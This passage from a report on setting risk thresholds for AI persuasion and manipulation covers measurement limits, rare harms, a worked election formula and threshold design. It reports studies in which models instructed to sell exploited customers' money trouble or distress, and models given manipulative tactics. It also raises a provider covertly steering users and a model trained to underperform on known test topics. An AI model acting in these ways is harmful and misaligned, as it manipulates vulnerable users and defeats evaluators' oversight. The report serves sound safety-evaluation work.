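| Health, neutral or in agreement | 58% | 59% | 1 | 1.04 |

A developer that wanted a low figure for policy could report the result for people who already agreed, and one that wanted a high figure could report the result for opponents. In finance, the odds ratio is higher for people who already agreed than for opponents, although the two groups' shifts in percentage points are almost equal. The 4.76 is also higher than the 3.6 that Google DeepMind had judged to be below its alert threshold for the same model.

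People's starting views affect how much a message can move them. Someone at 90 on a 100-point scale can move up by only ten points, while someone at 20 can move up by 80. Opponents are also more likely to argue back. Undecided people may have weaker views and are close to the midpoint, so a small push can change which side they are on. The table combines neutral people with those who agreed, so it does not show how the undecided responded.

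The method of persuasion can also affect which side is easier to move. In the experiment on basic income, the overt chatbot had more effect on supporters than on opponents, but the covert assistant moved opponents by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022. Velez and colleagues link this to the assistant slipping in arguments for the policy more easily than arguments against it.

The chatbots argued against each person's existing view, so nearly everyone started out opposed. A real campaign that sends one message to the whole public also reaches people who already agree, so its average effect may be smaller. If a study reports the effect for each group, readers can recalculate the average for the population they care about. Suppose a conversation moves opponents by 15 points, undecided people by 10 and supporters by 3. The average is 11.6 points in a sample that is 60% opponents,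 20% undecided and 20% supporters. In an electorate that is 20% opponents, 20% undecided and 60% supporters, it is 6.8. The same correction works for age or education, but not for groups that the study left out.

### What an average hides

An average shift of two points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved two points, or that one person in fifty went from 0 to 100 and the others stayed where they were. The first result would matter in a close referendum, and the second would matter more if the ratings measured willingness to join a violent group.

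Researchers can't directly tell these apart with a standard experiment, because they see each person either with the conversation or without it, never both. They can still measure the average effect, because the average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two groups' averages. But they can't calculate the spread of the effects from the two groups' spreads in the same way.

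Comparing the whole distribution of ratings in the two groups can help. If one person in fifty jumps to a rating of 100, a group of 1,000 will have about 20 extra people at the top of the scale. The increase would stand out if only 10 people in the comparison group gave the top rating. If 50 people did, the difference between 50 and 70 would fall just short of statistical significance.

Even perfectly measured distributions may not show how far the model moved each person. For example, half the comparison group might end at 40 and half at 60, while half the people who talked with the model end at 60 and half at 80. The data would be the same whether the model moved everyone by 20 points or moved only the people who would otherwise have ended at 40, raising them to 80.

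For a yes-or-no outcome, the data set limits on how many people the model persuaded. If p₀ is the share who say yes without the model and p₁ the share who say yes with it, then:

p₁ − p₀ ≤ share persuaded ≤ the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀

If 30% of people are in favour without the model and 40% are in favour with it, the model persuaded at least 10% of people. It could have persuaded as many as 40%, if it also dissuaded the 30% who would otherwise have been in favour. The usual interpretation, that one person in ten changed their mind, assumes that the model dissuaded nobody.

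Subgroup analysis can show whether the effect is concentrated among certain people, such as those who are older or know little about money. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants in the finance experiments a short test of financial literacy, and a fraudster would presumably do best with people who score poorly on such a test. But comparing subgroups requires large samples. When a study is split into two equal halves, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many. Researchers who try many subgroups will also find some differences by chance, and they can't analyze traits they didn't measure.

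### Harms too rare to appear

Some harms may be too rare to occur even once in an experiment. If an outcome happens to a share p of people, the chance of seeing no cases among n participants is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if none of 610 people had an extreme reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 200.

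Only 421 of the 610 people in Google DeepMind's study talked with a model, which raises the limit to 0.7%. If half of them talked with Gemini 3 Pro, the limit for that model is 1.4%. In the larger study by Akbulut and colleagues, 6,812 people talked with the model, which would lower the limit to about 0.04%.

The participants talked with a model that the researchers had told to persuade them and had given manipulative tactics to use. Few users of an ordinary service meet such a model, so applying the half-percent limit to all of a service's billion users would give a figure, five million people, that is badly misleading on its own. If one user in 10,000 met such a model, 100,000 people would be exposed and the limit would be 500 extreme outcomes. This is still an upper limit, and the true number could be zero.

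The ceiling applies only to people like the participants and to outcomes that were possible in the study. Participants in the Gemini 3 Pro study could sign a petition or make a small donation. They could not have lost their savings, so the absence of such losses is not evidence about fraud.

Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 participants. If the harm were a hundred times as common in some vulnerable group, 3,000 members of that group would provide an equally strict test. But it is hardest to justify exposing these people to a manipulative model.

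### People a manipulator would choose

Recent research on vulnerable users has mostly studied the models' behaviour instead. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. The researchers first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

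To measure how far models target vulnerability, Jiang and colleagues paired each vulnerable customer's message with one saying the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. They then calculated how much more the sales goal increased exploitation of the first message than of the second. Across nine open-source models, the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for money trouble and 6.7 points larger for distress. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to fared no worse than those who said the opposite, and the models exploited a lack of knowledge slightly less than its opposite.

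Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the operator's choice, and 12 used distress or money trouble to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies. What counts as exploitation is partly a matter of judgement, and the two language models that labelled the replies agreed only moderately about it.

The customers in this study were invented, so it measures the model's propensity and can't show whether vulnerable people are easier to persuade. It does show a problem with applying a panel average to vulnerable people. They may respond differently to the same message, but the model may also send them a different message. If nobody in an experiment mentions being in distress, reweighting its results can't correct for that difference in messages.

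*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports that pessimistic language from a chatbot could put people in a negative emotional state that made them more likely to comply. People already in such a state would plausibly be easier to influence, though a low mood during an experiment is much milder than a crisis.

Researchers cannot ethically run the most direct test, randomly assigning people in crisis to a chatbot that tries to exploit them. Even in their low-stakes experiments, Akbulut and colleagues told participants afterwards what was made up and used a quiz to check that they understood. They leave vulnerable populations to future work and name mental health, companionship and romance as settings that may also need study.

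The researchers could make the model more adversarial when another language model played the participant. In those conversations, 64.5% of messages from the model instructed to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% in conversations with real people. The simulated conversations show more fully what the model will say, but without human participants they can't show whether its messages persuade or harm people.

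Researchers can study unusual groups more freely when the persuasion is meant to help. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), for example, used chatbots to intervene with people who post toxic comments online. Researchers can also study conversations that have already happened, such as those attached to consumer complaints. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones with 79% accuracy, although the classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data.

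### Electorates and decision-makers

The two kinds of target that the European Code names, large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, call for different evidence. For mass opinion change, the relevant population is everyone the campaign could reach. An average from a representative sample is a sensible place to start, but it can miss the effect of a campaign aimed at a minority. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), a submission from a European democracy organisation, warns that personalised ads and synthetic voice calls could discourage people from voting, especially in vulnerable or marginalised groups. If a campaign kept home a quarter of the voters in a community that made up 4% of the electorate, the number of people voting would fall by about one percent. A national survey could easily miss that drop, even though the community would be badly harmed.

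An average effect is of little use for judging the risk to decision-makers, because an attacker may need to persuade only one of them. Officials have advisers and are used to being lobbied, so they should be harder to fool than survey volunteers. But an attacker can study one official for months and tailor every message to them.

Researchers could ask former officials to make decisions in a simulated crisis while a model tried to mislead them. The stakes would be fictitious, so this would be easier to justify than an experiment on people in distress, but the sample would be small. If the model misled none of 50 participants, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 officials independently would have about a 70% chance of misleading at least one.

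## Working back from a harm to a threshold

A developer that has measured a shift in opinion must then judge whether the shift is dangerous. It could instead start from a harm it wants to prevent and calculate how persuasive a model would have to be to cause it. No published threshold for manipulation comes with such a calculation.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend this order for AI risks in general. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. For example, it might decide that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. It then maps the routes from the model's abilities to the damage and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. They found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could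 lead to large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that was.

For persuasion, the steps would be:

1. Name the harm, who would cause it and whom they would target.
2. Estimate how many of the targets the persuader would reach, how much of the effect would last, and how much would survive rival messages.
3. Solve for the immediate effect that would produce the harm.
4. Set an alert threshold below that effect.

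When the harm depends on people changing sides, a simple formula connects these quantities:

S = N × r × e × p × c

Here S is the number of people who end up switching, N is the size of the target population, and r is reach, the share of that population that has the persuasive interaction. The immediate effect, e, is the net share of those people who change sides, which a persuasion experiment can estimate. Persistence, p, is the fraction of the effect that remains when it matters, and c is the fraction that rival messages do not cancel. Solving for the effect gives:

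e = S ÷ (N × r × p × c)

### An invented election

Suppose five million people vote in an election between two candidates, and the harm is that someone uses a chatbot to change the margin by one percentage point, or 50,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one. So the harm requires 25,000 people to switch, or one voter in 200.

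If the persuader reaches 10% of voters, 40% of the effect lasts until polling day and half of that survives the other side's messages, the required effect is

25,000 ÷ (5,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

With a reach of 50%, it is only 5 points. The table adds some other cases.

| Scenario | Reach | Effect that lasts | Effect that survives rival messages | Required immediate effect |
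|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting campaign with a 1% response rate | 1% | 40% | 50% | 250 points (impossible) |
| Large campaign months before the vote | 10% | 40% | 50% | 25 points |
| The same campaign in the final days | 10% | 80% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| Very large campaign months before the vote | 50% | 40% | 50% | 5 points |
| Provider steers half of all voters until polling day, unopposed | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1 point |
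| Provider steers every voter until polling day, unopposed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5 points |

The texting campaign can't cause this harm however good its chatbot is. Even if everyone who replied switched sides, only 10,000 of those switches would last until polling day. A developer could rule out this scenario without running a persuasion experiment, as long as it was confident about the response rate.

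In the other cases the model matters, but whether it crosses the threshold depends heavily on the campaign's reach. In one experiment, a single overt conversation moved a hypothetical vote on universal basic income by 21 points. A model with that effect on a real vote would be just below the threshold if the campaign reached 10% of voters, and at four times the threshold if it reached 50%.

The formula multiplies averages, which is a simplification. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* notes that political conversations with chatbots probably come mostly from people with a strong interest in politics, who are usually harder to persuade. If the people a campaign can most easily reach are harder to persuade than average, the formula will overstate the number of switches. It could also understate the number, because a campaign might talk to the same person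 several times.

### How bad is one point?

OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so it doesn't apply to a change in an election margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published rules, also criticizes OpenAI's framework for not attaching probabilities to its risk tolerances.

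Probability matters here because a one-point change usually leaves the winner the same. It changes the winner only if the favoured candidate would otherwise have lost by less than a point. If that happens in one election in 40, the attack has a 2.5% chance of deciding a given election, but a company that tried it in 40 countries would expect to decide one election. Some people would also count the covert attempt as a serious harm even if it didn't change the winner.

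This is a political judgement rather than a technical one. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to make such choices. They also think that harms such as disinformation and social disruption need suitable metrics first, and they warn against neglecting these harms because deaths are easier to count.

### What the field experiment can't exclude

A company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience, and it can keep steering people until they vote. If its assistant shifted votes by an average of one percentage point across all voters, 50,000 people would switch, twice as many as needed to cause the harm.

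Eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income moved a hypothetical vote by one point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. At the top of that interval, 185,000 voters would switch in the invented election. So the experiment can't rule out a provider-wide scenario, even though it found covert persuasion far weaker than an open argument.

The assistant in the experiment argued against each participant's existing view, whereas a company backing one candidate could only win over people who didn't already support that candidate. Correcting for this makes the scenario less alarming, but not by enough to dismiss it. If half the electorate didn't already support the candidate, a one-point effect on that half would produce 25,000 switches, just enough to cause the harm.

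A much larger study could settle the question for basic income. The comparison included 2,566 people. By a rough calculation, if the true effect was zero, a study with the same design would need about 29,000 people to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect was below one point, and about 117,000 to have the same chance of showing that it was below half a point. Few organisations other than the providers have that many users to study, and running the study would mean covertly trying to persuade some of those users.

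The real effect on an election would probably be smaller, because the researchers deliberately picked an easy subject and expected less movement in a prominent election. Only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform during the experiment were about the 2026 midterms.

### Policy views are not votes

The calculation so far treats a change in someone's answer about a policy as a change in their vote. But people can change their minds about basic income and still vote for the same party because they care more about something else, so the formula also needs to include the share of opinion changes that become vote changes.

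If that share is one in five, every required effect is five times as large. A campaign that reaches half the electorate needs 25 points instead of 5, and one that reaches 10% needs 125, which is impossible. The provider that steers every voter needs 2.5 points, which is still within the interval from the field experiment.

There is no good estimate of this share, and it may not be constant. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, in which models tried to get them to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. But the chatbot versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in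 the second.

These correlations are very uncertain because there were so few versions. The 95% interval around the first runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so the two effects could still be moderately related. An instruction to supply information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others). A developer that tested only the instruction that changes opinions most could therefore underestimate what the model can get people to do.

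The effects on signing were also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A campaign could therefore change an election by getting its own supporters to vote, without changing anyone's mind. Each extra voter changes the margin by one vote, rather than the two gained when someone switches sides, so this route needs about 50,000 extra voters. An experiment that counts only changes of opinion would not detect this effect.

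### Harms that don't need to last

For fraud, the size of each loss matters, but persistence matters little because the victim needs to believe the fraudster only until the money is gone. There may also be no rival messages.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula of this kind for misuse risks. The formula multiplies the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success does, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. The paper applies it to cyberattacks and biological weapons and doesn't cover persuasion, but the formula suits fraud well.

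In the earlier example, a fraud ring would have 2,000 victims with human callers and 20,000 with a model. If each victim loses $20,000, the ring makes $40 million without the model and $400 million with it, so the additional harm is $360 million. For the additional harm to reach a billion dollars, the model would have to deceive 2.6% of the two million people it talks to, instead of 1%.

The derived threshold of 2.6% is much lower than most people would guess from the word "substantial". It assumes the ring can find two million people who will talk to it. The billion-dollar figure comes from OpenAI's 2026 document, where it refers to losses from a single incident, so someone would also have to decide whether two million separate conversations count as one incident.

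### Setting the alert threshold

An alert threshold has to be low enough to allow for users who get more out of the model than the developer's testers did, and for improvement before the next assessment. In the election where the campaign reaches half the voters, the required effect is 5 points. If the developer's test produces only 75% of the effect that a determined user could get, that user could reach 5 points when the measured effect is 3.75 points. If models might also become 25% more persuasive between assessments, the alert threshold should be 3 points.

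Both allowances are guesses, and the first may be too small. In Hackenburg and colleagues' large study of UK political issues, the average combination of model, training and instructions had about 60% of the estimated effect of the best one.

Conversations with current models have moved opinions on some policies by around 20 points in surveys. In this scenario, current models would already exceed both thresholds unless only a small share of those changes of opinion became votes. But the scenario assumes that a campaign holds persuasive conversations with half of an electorate, and no campaign has come close to doing so. The survey results therefore don't show that current models can swing elections, and the assumption about reach needs as much scrutiny as the model.

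### Other anchors

Developers could avoid these estimates by tying the threshold to something easier to observe. The table compares a threshold derived from a harm with the main alternatives.

| Anchor | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effect size | A shift of 10 points in a survey experiment | Easy to test and repeat | The same effect can be harmless or serious, depending on reach |
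| Better than human experts | More persuasive than champion debaters | Easy to explain | Ignores cost and volume |
| Cost per persuaded person | Cheaper than a campaign ad | Includes the cost of finding listeners | Changes with advertising prices, even if the model doesn't |
| Uplift over existing tools | A campaign achieves much more than it could without the model | Matches the idea of added risk | Someone still has to say how much more is too much |
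| Derived from a harm | 5 points, if a campaign reaches half the voters | Connects the number to a consequence | Needs uncertain estimates |

A threshold set at a fixed effect size can also go out of date. Shanghai AI Lab's early-warning threshold is a 60% success rate. In one test from the 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four other recent models all scored above 80% with another model as the listener. The success rate also hardly distinguishes between models when it is near 100%. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 98.8% of the time and Qwen3-Max 95.5%, but Gemini's average shift was 5.2 points on a ten-point scale and Qwen's was 3.3.

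A threshold stated as a relative increase, such as "50% more persuasive than the last model", has a similar problem. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The expert anchor doesn't correspond to a level of harm either, since models have arguably passed it in text-based persuasion without visible large-scale harm.

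Cost is more informative. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, so the 25,000 switches would cost $1.2 to $1.85 million, compared with $2.5 million for their video ads. The chatbot figures are generous because they are based on its survey effect carrying over in full. Many campaigns could afford either method, so cost is probably not what prevents this harm. Cost would work better as an anchor for groups that have very little money, or for fraud, where the proceeds have to exceed the costs.

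Uplift is the closest of these to a derived threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts a capability threshold at the level where access to a model would significantly improve someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. The comparison is sensible, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers measure added risk against different baselines, which makes their conclusions hard to compare.

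### What biology has and persuasion lacks

Several developers have settled on roughly the same uplift threshold for biological weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), they generally agree that the threshold is met when a model, compared with other available resources, significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

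This names an actor, an outcome and a comparison. Some companies give more detail. The version of Anthropic's threshold that the Forum quotes specifies attackers with a basic scientific or technical education, funding and up to a year, and uses online resources from 2023 as the baseline. Fixing the baseline at 2023 keeps it from rising as other AI tools improve. A rising baseline could hide a steady increase in danger.

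Nobody has agreed on which actor a manipulation threshold should assume. It could be a campaign, a foreign government, a fraud ring or the company that runs the model. In the invented election, the required effect ranges from half a point to more than 100 points depending on the actor.

A biological uplift study recruits people to play the attacker and compares those who have the model with those who don't, whereas a persuasion experiment recruits the targets. The persuasion experiment therefore measures what happens once a conversation begins, but not what the attacker would have to do to start one. A true uplift study of persuasion would randomly give some campaign teams a model and others only the usual tools, and count how many people each team persuaded.

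The outcome-based thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum describes fit step one well, but they depend on whether a model could *uniquely* enable the harm. This is a problem for persuasion because a model would almost never be the only way to cause the harm. For example, a few million dollars of advertising might also win 25,000 votes. A threshold based on how much more likely or larger the model makes the harm would avoid this problem.

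*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a harmful outcome as a gate that an attacker reaches by climbing a ladder of money, skills, materials and access. Each attacker starts with some of these, and AI supplies others. For example, AI can write propaganda at scale, but it does not supply a trusted audience or a platform. A company with a popular assistant starts with the audience it needs, whereas someone running a texting campaign lacks most of theirs.

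CSIS also uses biology to warn against measuring only one step toward a harm. In one study, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the whole process. Similarly, AI could greatly raise the odds that people change their opinions and still have little or no effect on an election.

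The Forum concedes that "significant" has no agreed definition, and Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to derive a numerical threshold for biological weapons. But a biological threshold at least specifies whose abilities to test and what those people should be trying to do.

### The fields of a usable threshold

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes testing a threshold by whether several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. This is a good test, and the manipulation thresholds published so far would probably fail it. A usable threshold would specify at least the fields below, which are filled in for the election in which a campaign reaches half the voters.

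| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Choice of candidate, and whether the person votes |
| Comparator | Campaign material that people wrote without AI; a further group receives no message |
| Population | Registered voters, weighted to match the electorate's mix of opponents, undecided people and supporters |
| Elicitation | The most effective of several instructions, with safeguards off and training for persuasion allowed |
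| Duration | One conversation of up to 15 minutes; outcomes measured immediately and a month later |
| Metric | Percentage-point difference in the share choosing the candidate, with the counts for each group |
| Decision rule | Below the alert threshold only if the upper end of the one-sided 95% interval is under 3 points |

The outcome has to be something people choose or do. Ratings of how persuasive a message seems are not enough because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they rarely correlate with how much the message changes people's minds.

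The size of the effect can depend on the population even when the topic and the task stay the same. In the field experiment on basic income, one overt conversation moved registered voters by 0.36 standard deviations. When the same researchers ran a similar test on Prolific, the effect was 0.56 with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. A developer's model could be above a threshold with one group of participants and below it with another.

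Elicitation is probably the easiest field to get wrong. Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than it does when assessing the risk, and says its evaluations should be conservative for this reason. A threshold should therefore set a minimum effort, such as how many instructions to try and how many pilot conversations to run for each.

The duration field lets evaluators replace one of the guesses with a measurement. If 60% of the effect remained after a month instead of 40%, the required effect in this election would fall from 5 points to 3.3, and the alert threshold should fall too.

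The decision rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. With 210 people per group, about the size of Google DeepMind's likely comparison, the upper end of the interval would be about 8 points even if the measured difference was zero, so the model would not pass. The study would need about 3,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing a model with no advantage over the campaign material, or 7,700 if the true advantage was one point. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce the required sample sizes.

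Anterola and colleagues use the opposite rule for cyberattacks. Their lowest threshold applies when the *lower* end of the interval for a model's success rate on a simulated network attack is above zero, with the number of trials and the computing budget fixed in advance. They hoped this would keep a single lucky run from deciding the verdict, but with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough to put the lower end above zero.

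Evaluators who use the lower end of the interval call a model dangerous only once they have good evidence that it is. That is defensible for a task that no earlier model could complete, because any success is a clear change. Persuasion doesn't start from zero, since even a leaflet persuades some people, so evaluators need to know whether the effect is small enough. The upper end of the interval shows this directly. Fixing the trials and the budget in advance is a good idea under either rule.

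### Are the inputs just guesses?

Many of the estimates this calculation needs are unreliable. Nobody knows what share of an electorate a chatbot campaign could reach in 2028, or how much of its effect rival messages would cancel. Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main argument against risk thresholds, so they recommend that such estimates inform capability thresholds without determining them.

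However, a developer that leaves the estimates out is still guessing. To call a five-point effect safe, it has to assume something about how many people will experience it, and readers can't challenge an assumption it hasn't written down.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) handles uncertain inputs by collecting expert estimates as ranges, then running simulations that draw many combinations of values from those ranges. The simulations produce a distribution of possible harm instead of a single figure.

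The same approach would show how uncertain a persuasion threshold is. Suppose the best guesses are that a campaign reaches 25% of voters, 40% of the effect lasts and 50% survives rival messages, so the required effect is 10 points. Suppose the estimate of reach could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, persistence by a factor of 1.5, and survival by a factor of two. If these are 90% ranges and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the required effect is about 2.6 to 39 points.

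That range is too wide to support a precise threshold, and it includes most of the effects that experiments have found. Better data on reach would help most. If the developer knew the reach exactly, the range would narrow to between 4.5 and 22 points, whereas knowing the persistence exactly would hardly change it. Another persuasion experiment would narrow the range only if it measured one of these inputs.

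Some conclusions also hold across the whole range of guesses. With a 1% response rate, the texting campaign can't move the margin by a point unless the persuasive effect is very large, even if every other input is several times more favourable than the best guess. Anterola and colleagues report a similar result for cyberattacks. They put existing damage at about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and find that public access to a sufficiently capable model would add more than $1 billion of harm at either end of that range. Persuasion has no comparable baseline, because nobody counts the votes that manipulation has changed.

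### Would precise numbers invite gaming?

A developer that wants to stay below 3 points could compare its model with an unusually persuasive leaflet, choose candidates about whom everyone has already made up their minds, or write a weak instruction. It could also raise the threshold by lowering its estimate of reach. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to have an incentive to produce low estimates, and uncertain inputs make this easier because each choice can look reasonable.

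Their remedies are outside assessors, checks by regulators, and splitting a risk into parts that different people estimate. For persuasion, one group could estimate reach and another persistence, while the team running the experiment isn't told what effect would cross the threshold. An outside assessor could also choose the leaflet and the topics, and keep the topics secret until testing begins so that the developer can't train the model to do badly on them.

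Companies can also game vague thresholds. If the threshold is a "substantial" change in beliefs, a company can decide what "substantial" means after it has seen the result. Koessler and colleagues think fixing a limit in advance helps prevent this motivated reasoning. A company can still game a numerical threshold, but only through its choice of materials and estimates, which an auditor can examine.

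### Do platforms and campaigns matter more?

The strongest objection is that a threshold on the model is the wrong place to act. In the formula, halving the number of people a campaign can contact reduces the harm as much as halving the model's persuasive effect. Limits on bulk messaging, rules for campaigns and audits of popular assistants might achieve more than further tests. OpenAI made a related argument when it dropped persuasion from its framework, and Google relies partly on what it calls social defences.

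This is largely right for campaigns that have to find their own audience. It is less convincing for a provider that steers its own users, because the company causing the harm would have to apply the safeguards itself. It is also less convincing for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them later.

A derived threshold helps to show how strong safeguards on use need to be, even where those safeguards matter most. Suppose a model shifts votes by 15 points, 40% of that effect lasts and half survives rival messages. To keep vote switches below 25,000, safeguards would have to prevent any campaign from reaching more than one voter in six. Anterola and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for cyberattacks. Under their central assumptions, which they describe as illustrative, access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of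 what public access allows to keep the added harm below a billion dollars.

A developer could therefore release a highly persuasive model in a form that limits its reach, and hold back a less persuasive one that it planned to build into every phone.
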